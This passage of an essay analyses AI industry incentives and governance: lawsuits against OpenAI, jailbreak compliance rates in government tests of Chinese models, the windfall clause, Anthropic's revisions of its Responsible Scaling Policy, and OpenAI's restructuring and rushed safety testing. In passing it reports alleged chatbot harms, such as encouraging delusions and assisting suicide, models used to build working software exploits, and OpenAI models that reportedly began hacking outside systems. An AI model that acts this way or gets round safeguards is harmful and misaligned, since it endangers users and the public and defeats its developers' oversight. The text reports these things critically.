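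Public ridicule ended the April update within days because the fault was obvious. Harm that happens slowly or in private is more likely to end up in court. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on October 14, 2026, after Florida did in June. Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (October 2026) reports their central claim, that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. The complaints allege that ChatGPT encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted suicide and violence or failed to discourage them. OpenAI replies that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states on policies for the whole industry. No court has ruled on the claims. OpenAI has a commercial reason to want industry-wide policies, because a company that restricts its chatbot may lose users to competitors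 that don't restrict theirs.

### Safeguards that customers don't ask for

A buyer who wants help with programming gains nothing from a model's refusal to help someone else attack a hospital. When Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026, it published coding scores but no safeguard results, according to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). In CAISI's own tests, GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious hacking requests, even when testers used a jailbreak, a prompt written to defeat a model's safeguards. But it never refused in ten tasks that involved building working attacks on software, and it answered sensitive biology questions more often than American models did.

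In CAISI's September 2025 evaluation, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8 percent for the American models. CAISI isn't neutral, since part of its job is to advance American leadership in AI, but British testers have reached similar conclusions. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Kimi K3 helped with offensive hacking without objection when Britain's AISI and CAISI examined it jointly.

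Better refusals would solve only part of the problem, because anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own computers can remove them. In DeepSeek's tests, published with the R1 paper in *Nature* in September 2025, the model scored about as well as GPT-4o on safety. It scored better with an external filter, but anyone who downloads R1 can leave the filter out.

Chinese companies have made safety promises too. In December 2024, 17 of them, including DeepSeek and Zhipu (now Z.ai), signed commitments to test their models for dangerous behavior and to be open about risks. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment called these commitments similar to Western companies' pledges in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (2025). DeepSeek released R1 a month after the signing without a detailed safety report. Z.ai was more careful in August 2026, when it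 withheld GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while vetted security partners tested the model, as *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* recounts. The delay was a real sacrifice for a company whose rivals were releasing models every few weeks, but two weeks is a short time for testing before an irreversible release. In October, Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to turn published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users had received the fixes, for roughly $1,000 each.

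### Goods without paying customers

Some safety research, such as testing whether a model would deceive its developer, helps every company once it is published, including those that spent nothing on it. Each company therefore has a reason to let others pay for it.

Markets neglect medicines for poor people because the patients who would benefit can't pay. Trouiller and colleagues (2002), in *Drug Development for Neglected Diseases*, counted 1,393 new drugs that reached the market between 1975 and 1999, of which only 16 were for tropical diseases or tuberculosis. AI may make such drugs cheaper to discover, but somebody still has to fund the trials and buy the doses. Governments and donors can be the buyers. In 2009 they committed $1.5 billion to buying pneumococcal vaccines for poor countries at an agreed price, and manufacturers expanded production to supply them.

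AI companies could also pay for such goods out of their own profits, if those become large enough. O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020), in *The Windfall Clause*, proposed that companies bind themselves in advance to give away part of any extreme profits. The clause measures a company's annual profit as a share of world output and applies rising rates to successive bands, like an income tax. Suppose the rate is zero on profits up to 0.1 percent of world output, 1 percent on the band from there to 1 percent, and 20 percent on the band from 1 to 10 percent. If world output is $100 trillion, a company with a profit of $2 trillion owes:

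- nothing on the first $100 billion
- $9 billion on the next $900 billion
- $200 billion on the last $1 trillion

The total is $209 billion, about a tenth of the profit. A company that earned $100 billion would owe nothing.

O'Keefe and colleagues give several reasons why a company might sign. The promise costs little while a windfall is unlikely and far off, and it can win goodwill from governments, the public and the company's own staff. If rivals sign as well, each has less to lose if another wins, and in the race model of Armstrong and colleagues this makes the leader more careful. But the expected cost of signing rises as a windfall becomes more plausible, and investors who value a company at close to a trillion dollars are already counting on very large profits. A company that big might also be able to evade the clause, for example by spending money on more computers before it counts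 as profit.

No frontier AI company is known to have signed a windfall clause. The OpenAI Foundation's stake in OpenAI serves a similar purpose, and Amodei wrote in January 2026 that Anthropic's founders had pledged to give away 80 percent of their wealth. That pledge binds the founders but not Anthropic's other shareholders. Even if every company signed a windfall clause, it would pay out only after one of them had earned the windfall, too late to fund the safety research needed before then.

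## Anthropic's attempt to make safety a competitive advantage

Customers seldom pay for safeguards that protect other people, so Anthropic's strategy is to find other rewards for safety, mainly by appealing to the engineers and researchers whom every AI company wants to hire. Its founders left OpenAI to build a company that gave safety a higher priority. They hope for what Amodei calls a "race to the top," in which competition makes the industry safer without an agreement among rivals.

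### How a safer practice is supposed to spread

In his November 2026 essay, Amodei describes three ways a careful company can change how other companies behave. It can publish technical methods for them to use. It can adopt responsible practices that attract talented people, so rivals feel they must adopt the same practices. And it can publish detailed studies of AI's risks, which help the public oversee the whole industry.

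Hiring is the most specific of these mechanisms. When a candidate with several job offers chooses Anthropic because of a practice it has adopted, Amodei asks the new recruit to tell the companies they turned down that this was the reason. Once a few recruits have done so, he writes, the other companies become much more interested in the practice "almost without fail." He sometimes sees a similar effect among customers and in the media, and compares the process to Adam Smith's invisible hand because nobody has to negotiate.

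The payoffs from the prisoner's dilemma show how strong this pull has to be. Two careful companies get 3 each, while a fast company facing a careful one gets 4 and leaves its rival with 1. Suppose staff and customers worth b points move from the fast company to the careful one, so that the fast company gets 4 − b and the careful one gets 1 + b. If b is more than 1, each company does better by being careful whatever its rival does. Once both are careful, no staff or customers move, but the threat of losing them keeps both companies careful. But if the payoff to a fast company facing a careful one rises from 4 to 8 before anyone moves, b has to exceed 5. A safety practice that spreads while AI is a modest business may therefore not survive if the rewards for rushing become enormous.

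Amodei's evidence for the hiring effect is his own experience as a recruiter, and he doesn't identify X. Also, job candidates can reward only what they can see from outside the company. They can more easily tell whether a company has published a safety policy than whether it would follow the policy when that required a large sacrifice, so the hiring effect should spread the visible parts of a practice first.

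Staff and customers can also punish Anthropic. Huamani (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* that the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned in September, writing that Anthropic and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives." Dubach (2026) notes in *Two Anthropics* that the US government, a large customer, wanted fewer restrictions. Anthropic refused to relax its limits on military use of its models, and ended up in a contracting dispute and a court fight with the government.

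Amodei admits that the strategy works best for the leading company, which has more influence over the others' standards, but that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. He insists that a race to the top doesn't mean hurrying to build safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI. Still, a company that wants the most influence has to stay at the front, and to outsiders it looks much like a company that only wants to win. Its lead can give it time for precautions, as in the 2013 race model, but the companies behind it may take more risks to catch up.

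### What rivals copied from the scaling policy

Anthropic's best-known safety practice is its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of if-then promises first published in September 2023. For instance, if a model became able to help people make biological weapons, Anthropic would need stricter safeguards against misuse of the model and theft of its parameters. Anthropic called each set of safeguards an AI Safety Level, or ASL. If the models improved faster than the safeguards, the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models," according to the original wording quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

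OpenAI published its *Preparedness Framework* three months later, and Google DeepMind published its *Frontier Safety Framework* in May 2024. By early 2026, 11 companies besides Anthropic had such frameworks, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund's analysis on the blog of the research organization GovAI. Anthropic (2026) counts this as a success for the race to the top. It adds that some companies now use classifiers similar to its own to detect and block requests for help with biological weapons and answers that provide it.

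Dubach objects that the similarity between the frameworks doesn't prove that Anthropic's led to the others, because all the companies faced the same pressure from regulators. The timing supports him. Before its AI summit in November 2023, the British government asked leading companies to set out their safety policies. Google DeepMind released its framework days before the next summit, in Seoul, where 16 companies promised to write one. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, was also promoting the idea. Anthropic's example probably mattered, since officials could point to a policy that a frontier developer had already adopted, but it worked through governments more than through recruitment. Lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union later required developers to publish frameworks of this kind.

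The three companies' frameworks resembled each other in their weaknesses too:

| Company | If a model became dangerous before safeguards were ready | If a rival went ahead without safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Pause training (2023) | May lower its own safeguards (October 2024) |
| Google DeepMind | Put development or release on hold, or take other precautions (2024) | May not adopt some safeguards unless others do (February 2025) |
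| OpenAI | Not release a model rated "high" risk, nor develop one rated "critical" any further (2023) | May adjust its requirements (April 2025) |

Anthropic's exception began as a narrow footnote. Williams and Freund explain that the 2023 policy allowed the company to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency," such as a reckless rival about to cause a global catastrophe that Anthropic's AI could help prevent. The second version, in October 2024, required only that a rival be about to pass one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards. In that case, Anthropic promised to press the US government to act. OpenAI's later clause also set conditions, requiring the company to confirm that the risk had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly and keep its safeguards at a more protective level.

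Conditional promises can support cooperation, as in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, but they deter only a company that would suffer if others stopped cooperating. A developer that releases a dangerous model loses little if Anthropic then weakens its own safeguards, since the added danger falls mostly on the public. If several companies' frameworks allow them to weaken safeguards in response to a competitor, one careless company can free all the others to do so.

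Anthropic also adjusted its requirements as they became harder to meet. In 2024 it disclosed that it had finished a round of tests three days late, and its revised policy extended the interval between tests from three months to six. According to Anthropic's record of the policy's versions (2026), the change was meant to avoid rushed, lower-quality work. In May 2025, the month it first put ASL-3 safeguards into use, Anthropic stopped requiring its ASL-3 security standard to withstand sophisticated insiders. It argued that the few employees able to steal a model didn't much affect the risks in question. That may be right, but Anthropic both set the standard and decided whether it had met it.

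### Dropping the promise to pause

On February 24, 2026, Anthropic replaced the whole policy with version 3.0. The main changes were:

| Subject | Earlier versions | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risk | A commitment not to train or deploy such models without adequate safeguards | No general commitment to pause |
| Theft by state-backed hackers | Stronger security required at higher danger levels | Stronger security recommended to the industry |
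| AI that can do entry-level AI research | A written case that the risks are acceptable | No separate threshold |
| Public reporting | Reports on models' capabilities and safeguards | An assessment of overall risk every three to six months, plus a list of safety goals |

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) still sets out the practices the company thinks all developers should follow, but adds that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally." It explains the change as a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others went on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an Anthropic executive telling *TIME* that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead."

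The company gave further reasons in its announcement. Its tests often couldn't establish whether a model had crossed a threshold. By 2026 its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But a large laboratory trial hadn't shown that the risk was high either. This uncertainty made it harder to persuade governments and rivals to act. The US government had meanwhile shifted its focus to growth and competitiveness. The highest level of security, against the most capable states, was "currently not possible," according to a report by the research organization RAND.

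The argument about falling behind leads every company in a prisoner's dilemma to go fast. Anthropic acknowledged in the policy that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen," so it dropped the promise before any rival had forced it to choose. But it had a good reason not to wait, because a company that makes a costly promise has an incentive to find that its model hasn't quite reached the threshold that triggers it, and to word its risk assessments accordingly.

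Williams and Freund found this second reason persuasive. They expected that Anthropic would never have paused, and thought admitting this was better than keeping the promise and using the exception. But they also thought a pause would have been a credible signal of danger that might have moved governments to act, and that a report in which a company admits to high risk while justifying a release won't have the same effect. They worried that other companies would use the revision as an excuse to weaken their own promises without adding new reporting.

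Others were less sympathetic. Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers considered the commitments broken, and that some had concluded that no AI company's safety promises were worth anything. The earlier exception weakens the claim that Anthropic broke its promise, since it had never bound itself unconditionally. But Williams and Freund note that many people believed the commitment was binding and that Anthropic did nothing to correct them. Recruits who joined because of the policy may have been among them.

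Version 3.0 still includes some commitments that depend on competitors:

- If Anthropic has a clear lead, it will delay a highly capable model until it can argue strongly that it has contained the catastrophic risk, for as long as the lead lasts.
- If every competitor with such a model has strong safeguards, it will match them, and delay if necessary.
- If one competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost, it will make a serious effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay.

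The last commitment puts a race to the top in writing, but only for improvements that burden Anthropic no more than the rival. None of the three commitments requires a delay when several companies are close together and at least one is careless, which is the most dangerous situation in the race models. The second commitment also applies only if Anthropic has strong evidence about every competitor, and companies rarely have such evidence.

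Much of what replaced the promise to pause relies on Anthropic's own judgment. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company completed one of its new safety goals in October, almost three months early. It had built an automated system to find ways around its biological weapons safeguards and compared the results with those of outside hackers it pays to look for such flaws. The goal is concrete, but Anthropic chose it and graded the result. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, gives outsiders more to examine, including a long argument about misaligned models (models that pursue aims their developer didn't intend) and a list of ways the argument could be wrong.

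The revised policy faced a serious test within nine months. One of its thresholds is AI that doubles the pace at which AI capabilities improve. On November 10, Anthropic told prospective investors that it had "made a determination that we have met this threshold." Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes the filing and adds that the decision rested on expected progress and future models. A day earlier, Anthropic had said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, probably didn't meet the threshold. In version 3.0 of the policy, Anthropic recommends that any developer that reaches this threshold protect its models against the best-equipped attackers, including state-backed ones, but doesn't promise to do so itself.

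On November 30, Anthropic postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to the TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model* (2026). It also paused the general release of new advanced models, according to Eadicicco's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026). So the company can restrain itself without having promised to. But a voluntary delay gives rivals less assurance than a rule, because Anthropic can end it at any time. Six weeks is also much shorter than the time by which the best open-weight models trail the frontier, so the delay did little to test Anthropic's willingness to lose its place.

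### What investors can change

Anthropic went public on November 19, 2026. It raised more than $81 billion, the most any company has raised in an initial public offering, at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). Huamani reports that the market valued it at $1.75 trillion by the end of the day.

Anthropic's spending commitments show why investors might dislike a long pause. In a November 2026 securities filing, the company reported third-quarter revenue of $17 billion and about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. Those commitments equal about 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. Unless Anthropic can cancel or resell much of this capacity, it will have to pay for it whether or not it has a new model to sell, so it needs revenue to keep growing fast.

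Anthropic anticipated pressure of this kind. It is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' interests. In 2023 it added a second protection, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) describes a plan for the trustees to choose a growing share of the company's directors, eventually a majority. That majority would in principle let them replace a board that put profit ahead of safety, and the board appoints the chief executive.

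Their direct power over safety decisions is more limited. Under version 3.0 of the scaling policy, the board approves changes to the policy after consulting the trust, which has no veto. The board and the trust must both approve a risk report if Anthropic decides to proceed partly because its model adds little to the danger that rivals already pose, an argument that a competitive race makes tempting. In April 2026, Anthropic also let the trust request outside reviews of the company's risk reports and approve the reviewers.

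The trust's 2023 design allowed a sufficiently large majority of shareholders to change its powers without the trustees' consent. A stock market listing may make such a vote harder to organize, because it spreads shares among many more owners. The greater danger is probably indirect. If the share price falls after a delay, raising money will become more expensive for Anthropic, and employees who hold shares will lose some of their wealth. The hiring mechanism relies on staff who favor caution, and a listing would let those same people see each day how caution affects the value of what they own.

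The first evidence on this point is mildly encouraging for Anthropic. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the company's shares rose on the news of the November delay. Investors may have been relieved that Anthropic was avoiding a disaster, or pleased by Amodei's call for laws that would slow its rivals too. They may also have taken the delay as a sign that the next model was very powerful. One day's trading after a six-week postponement can't show how investors would react to a year without a new product.

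A listing also forces a company to tell investors about matters that could affect its shares, which is why Anthropic's determination about AI research appeared in a filing. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that the company's draft prospectus warned that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" while setting out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion. Companies list every serious risk partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning is weaker evidence of conscience than it may seem, though it does mean investors can't say they weren't told.

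### "Not a safe AI company"

The day before the listing, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signatories say Anthropic warns that recursively self-improving AI could escape human control "yet races to build it first." They say the company uses its reputation for safety to win over investors, staff and the public, and conclude that it "is not a safe AI company." More than 1,000 people signed within a week. The first signatories included the economist Oliver Hart, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and several winners of the Fields Medal in mathematics.

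Some signatories have interests of their own. Thomas Wolf co-founded Hugging Face, which distributes open-weight models, and Igor Babuschkin co-founded xAI and now runs another AI company. Dan Hendrycks, who heads the Center for AI Safety, has advised xAI. But the signatories disagree about the remedy. Some want to stop AI development and others want to accelerate it, so a single commercial motive is unlikely to explain the statement.

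Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, lists the center's three specific charges:

- Anthropic warns about recursive self-improvement while presenting it to investors as a core advantage.
- It dropped its unilateral commitments to pause.
- It lobbied to weaken AI safety bills.

The February revision confirms the second charge, though the statement's word "quietly" unfairly describes a change that Anthropic announced and explained at length. The first charge is harder to dismiss because Anthropic's models already help build their successors, and the company's value depends partly on how far that process can go.

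On the day of the listing, Amodei called the pull between safety and progress one of the "central tensions at the heart of the company." He compared Anthropic to a driver who could go at 200 miles an hour but chooses 90 and puts the remaining effort into driving safely. The old speed in his comparison was 60, so the driver is still speeding up. In his essay at the end of the month, he concedes "many mistakes" but argues that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission, and that the record supports the strategy overall. He also says the company would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, but he rejects a general halt because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

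The political communication scholar Dave Karpf accepts that Amodei is sincere but objects to his strategy. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) responds to Amodei's September proposal that companies slow down together and admit outside evaluators. He argues that every part of the proposal benefits Anthropic, which already runs the tests it wants the government to impose on its rivals. He adds that Amodei's worries weren't strong enough to delay the stock market listing. He thinks outside monitors have little power unless a government backs them with the threat of heavy fines.

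A rule that suits Anthropic may still be a good rule, and the declared aim of a race to the top is to make rivals match its practices. The company also agrees with part of Karpf's argument, writing in version 3.0 that it would probably be best for third parties to judge every frontier developer's safety case, possibly under national law. Williams and Freund thought in early 2026 that Anthropic was not yet lobbying for as much as this reasoning implied. In his November essay, Amodei asks for more, including legal speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Such limits would constrain the leading company more than requirements it already meets, so Anthropic's conduct when a legislature drafts them will be better evidence of its motives than its support for mandatory testing.

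## OpenAI: a nonprofit mission under investor pressure

OpenAI began with stronger protection from investors than Anthropic has ever had, because it had no investors at first. Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and others founded it in December 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would benefit everyone. Over the next ten years, it gave up much of that protection to raise money for computing power.

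### From donations to capped profits

Musk had pledged $1 billion in donations. In a court filing against him, OpenAI (2025) says he demanded that he control the organization or that his car company, Tesla, absorb it, and that he quit when the other founders refused. OpenAI has said it received roughly $130 million in total donations, far too little for the models it wanted to train.

In 2019 OpenAI therefore set up a for-profit subsidiary under the nonprofit's control. The first investors could earn up to 100 times their money, or $1 billion on a $10 million investment, and the nonprofit would receive any profit beyond that. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* said the cap removed an incentive to pursue unlimited profit at the risk of releasing something catastrophically dangerous. In the race models' terms, the cap made the prize smaller. But it took effect only after enormous success,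 so investors still had a strong reason to want OpenAI to reach that point quickly.

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI that July. OpenAI said in its announcement that building a product was the most obvious way to cover its costs, "but that would mean changing our focus" (quoted in Willison, 2026). It planned to license its technology instead, but three years later it released a product, ChatGPT.

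### The board that fired its chief executive

By 2023 the nonprofit's board had six seats, and no director could hold a financial interest in OpenAI. Fortune (2023) found that the board had full authority over the business and that investors had little protection against it. On November 17, the board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Microsoft offered jobs to Altman and any colleagues who followed him, and more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board.

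The directors had the legal power to remove Altman, but they couldn't make the staff stay. Many employees were about to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. Some were loyal to Altman, and the board barely explained its decision, so motives other than money may also have influenced them. Still, Anthropic's strategy relies on employees to reward caution, and OpenAI's employees sided with the chief executive against the directors whose job was to restrain him.

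### The 2025 recapitalization

In December 2024, OpenAI proposed to end its nonprofit's control of the business. A public benefit corporation would run the business instead, and the nonprofit would spend its share of the wealth on health care, education and science. Investors were pressing OpenAI to restructure. SoftBank, the Japanese group leading a $40 billion funding round, said in March 2025 that it might reduce its contribution from $30 billion to $20 billion if OpenAI hadn't restructured by the end of the year.

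OpenAI couldn't restructure freely, because state attorneys general supervise charities on behalf of the people they are meant to benefit. In this case, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), those people are "all of humanity." Under pressure from Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it has its headquarters, OpenAI agreed in May 2025 to leave the nonprofit in control. It completed the deal that October, with these owners:

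| Owner | Share | Approximate value |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation (the nonprofit) | 26% | $130 billion |
| Microsoft | 27% | $135 billion |
| Employees and other investors | 47% | $235 billion |

The restructuring replaced the profit caps with a warrant that entitles the foundation to more shares if their value rises at least tenfold within 15 years. If OpenAI issued no new shares, that rise would value the company at about $5 trillion. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), from a coalition that had campaigned against the original plan, warns that the warrant gives the foundation a reason to favor speed. Under the old caps, the nonprofit would also have received money if OpenAI succeeded on a huge scale, but there was no deadline.

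The attorneys general attached conditions, which the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) sets out in full. The main ones are:

- The foundation's board appoints the company's directors and can remove them.
- On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests.
- A safety committee of the foundation's board can halt a release, even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it.
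- The committee's chair may not sit on the company's board, and the foundation must have a second such director within a year.
- The company must report publicly every year on its progress toward the mission.
- The foundation must give California 21 days' notice before consenting to a change of control or of mission.

These conditions are much stricter than OpenAI's first proposal, but they depend on a separation between the foundation's board and the company's that hardly exists. Nine of the foundation's 11 directors also sat on the company's board in October 2026, according to OpenAI Report Card, an advocacy group's review of the deal's first year. When the foundation appoints the company's directors, most of its board members are appointing themselves. The second independent director, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, joined about six weeks before the deadline. Other shareholders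 can also dismiss directors by a two-thirds vote, but no more than a third of the board in any 12 months.

The safety committee had four members at the time of the deal. 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI*, an interview with Tyler Whitmer, a lawyer in the Not For Private Gain coalition, questions whether they have the will to use their power. The coalition wanted the committee to have full-time staff, since part-time directors can't easily second-guess thousands of engineers. Like Anthropic's trustees, the committee members depend on the company they oversee for much of what they know.

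Critics also point to the mission statement. *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026) reports that OpenAI dropped the word "safely" from it. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the 2018 charter had already stated the mission without that word, and Delaware's description of the mission still includes safe development. The rule about what directors may consider will probably matter more.

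Musk sued OpenAI in 2024, arguing that it had betrayed the charitable purpose he had donated to support. He also owned a competitor, xAI, which stood to gain if OpenAI found it harder to raise capital. The case went to trial in 2026 and made many internal documents public, but the new structure was still in place that October. The attorneys general, who had no competing product, had obtained more protection for the mission through negotiation than the lawsuit had.

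### What Delaware law requires of directors

Delaware's law on public benefit corporations requires directors to balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the public benefit named in the company's certificate of incorporation. The law doesn't specify how much weight each should get. Directors meet this duty if their decision is informed, disinterested, and not so unreasonable that no person of sound judgment would approve it.

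The law gives a cautious board a good defense against its investors, but it seldom forces a hasty board to slow down. Suppose a board delays a model for six months of extra tests and loses $5 billion in sales. If a shareholder sues, the directors can answer that they gave weight to public safety, and they will probably win. If the board instead skips the tests and releases the model, the directors can answer that they weighed the danger against the revenue and the model's usefulness, and the same lenient standard protects them.

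Only shareholders can sue to enforce the balance. They need to hold at least 2 percent of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth $2 million if that is less. At a valuation of $1.4 trillion, 2 percent is $28 billion, so a stock market listing would let far more people sue. Some of them might want more caution, but most people who buy shares want the price to rise. Someone harmed by a model can't sue under this law, but may have a claim under others.

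OpenAI's special rule for safety decisions is stronger, because it forbids directors to trade safety against profit. The attorneys general can also enforce it, either through the foundation's duties as a charity or, in California, by taking a breach of the agreement to court. But the rule doesn't explicitly cover matters such as lobbying against safety laws. The mission itself may also give directors reasons to hurry. The charter says that OpenAI must be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" to affect how AGI turns out. A director who believes this could approve a rushed release without considering shareholders, and an attorney general would struggle to prove a breach.

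Some directors have also held stakes in companies that do business with OpenAI. OpenAI Report Card lists holdings that emerged in Musk's lawsuit, including Altman's stakes of more than $2 billion in about nine such companies. Adam D'Angelo, a member of the safety committee at the time of the restructuring, held shares in Cerebras, a chipmaker that won a $20 billion contract from OpenAI. Shareholders in a chip supplier can gain when OpenAI grows quickly, but the law's lenient standard assumes that directors have no financial stake in their decisions. These holdings don't prove that anyone decided a safety question for money.

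### The promise to stop competing

To reduce the danger of a race, OpenAI promised in its 2018 charter that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. The charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. The details would depend on the case, but OpenAI expected the promise to apply, typically, once the other project was more likely than not to succeed within two years.

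Such a promise would be very useful if rivals could rely on it. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a leader with a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 0.5 can go no higher than a safety level of 0.6, because the runner-up would then cut its own safety enough to win. If the leader trusted the runner-up to stop, it could choose complete safety. But the runner-up is most tempted to break its promise when the leader believes it, because it could then win with a safety level just under 0.7. That would give it an expected payoff of just under 0.7, compared with 0.5 for keeping its promise.

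The wording of OpenAI's promise gives a rival little to rely on. OpenAI itself judges whether the other project shares its values, how close AGI is and who is ahead. A rival also has no contract to enforce, and the promise isn't in the company's certificate of incorporation, where Not For Private Gain says it would have to be to bind the company legally. But the attorneys general required OpenAI to publish the charter and treat it as a statement of its principles, so they might object if OpenAI ignored the promise.

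A large investor might not allow it either. According to Tech Brew, Dario Amodei's notes from his time at OpenAI show that protecting this clause was his top safety demand during the 2019 negotiations with Microsoft. As the deal closed, he found that Microsoft had gained the power to veto a merger. "Eighty per cent of the charter was just betrayed," he recalled (*The New Yorker*, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #16*). Amodei now runs OpenAI's main competitor and isn't a neutral witness. But his account is plausible, because Microsoft would probably want such a veto before paying for research that OpenAI might one day hand to someone else.

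Microsoft's contract once said that its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology would end when OpenAI achieved AGI, which left OpenAI free not to sell AGI. OpenAI gave up that freedom in the 2025 deal, and Willison noted that the clause itself appeared to end in April 2026.

The promise to stop and assist has survived, at least on paper. The charter was still on OpenAI's website in June 2026, and the agreements with the attorneys general still refer to it. Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*, concluded that OpenAI would no longer step aside, because a new statement of principles left the promise out. In that statement, *Our principles*, Altman (2026) expects periods when OpenAI will have to work with governments and other AGI developers to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further." That sounds more like a joint pause than a surrender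 to one rival, and the statement doesn't specify what would trigger it.

OpenAI has never announced that a competitor met the charter's conditions. The closest thing to a test came in November 2023, when OpenAI and Anthropic discussed a merger after Altman's dismissal. Drew reports Sutskever's testimony in *An OpenAI Founder Discusses Anthropic Merger Talks, Internal Beefs in Deposition* that Anthropic was initially excited about the idea, which might have put Amodei in charge of OpenAI. A leadership crisis prompted the talks, not an estimate that AGI was near, and they ended without a merger.

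If Anthropic claimed today that it qualified, OpenAI could easily refuse. It could say that it expected to reach AGI first, or use the Center for AI Safety's statement as an argument against Anthropic.

### Deadlines and safety tests

The best-documented complaints about rushed testing date from 2024 and 2025. In July 2024, *The Washington Post* reported that OpenAI had squeezed its tests of GPT-4o for catastrophic risks into one week to meet a May launch date. Staff received invitations to a launch party before the tests were finished. OpenAI presented the model one day before Google's annual developer conference. A member of the testing team told the newspaper that the team had completed the tests, but not in the best way. OpenAI said it "didn't cut corners" on safety but admitted that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

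The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that testers of OpenAI's models, who once had months, now often had days. OpenAI had spent six months testing GPT-4 before its release in 2023, while some people testing o3, a reasoning model, had less than a week. One person who had tested GPT-4 said that some of its dangerous capabilities were found only after two months. Some tests covered earlier versions of a model instead of the version customers would use.

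OpenAI replied that automation had made its testing more efficient, that the earlier versions were basically identical to the released ones, and that it tested thoroughly for catastrophic risks. Automation can fit more tests into a week, but it helps less with dangers that nobody has thought to test for. The two-month delay in finding some of GPT-4's capabilities suggests that people need time to find them. Most of the critics were anonymous, and neither report linked a particular harm to a shortened test. But both reports show that deadlines reduced the time for safety work while OpenAI's nonprofit still had full legal control of the company.

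In September 2026, Basu relayed a *New York Times* finding that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. By then the safety committee's new powers had been in force for most of a year. OpenAI did shelve one model that month, GPT-6.1 Astra, after it fell short in alignment tests.

### Losses and a postponed listing

OpenAI still depends on investors because it spends far more than it earns. In the third quarter of 2026, it had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion on revenue of $10 billion, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (November 2026).

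OpenAI's growth may also have stalled. Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (December 2026) puts annualized revenue at about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier, though OpenAI says it is growing rapidly. A widely reported figure of about $70 billion from September counted sales through partners in full. As part of the 2025 deal, OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of cloud services from Microsoft (Fortune, 2025), which equals about five years of revenue at the current rate.

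Altman said in September 2026 that OpenAI would not go public that year. He called it "an ill-advised moment to go public" because of concerns about AI safety, in an interview recounted in *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year* (Ma, 2026). He defended OpenAI's complicated structure by saying that the company has to be able to make decisions against its shareholders' interests, and said that it had discussed pausing when models reached new levels of capability.

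The postponement of OpenAI's listing is evidence that investors don't dictate everything the company does, because a listing would have raised money and given staff and early backers an easy way to sell their shares. Staying private also lets OpenAI delay a model without its share price falling that day.

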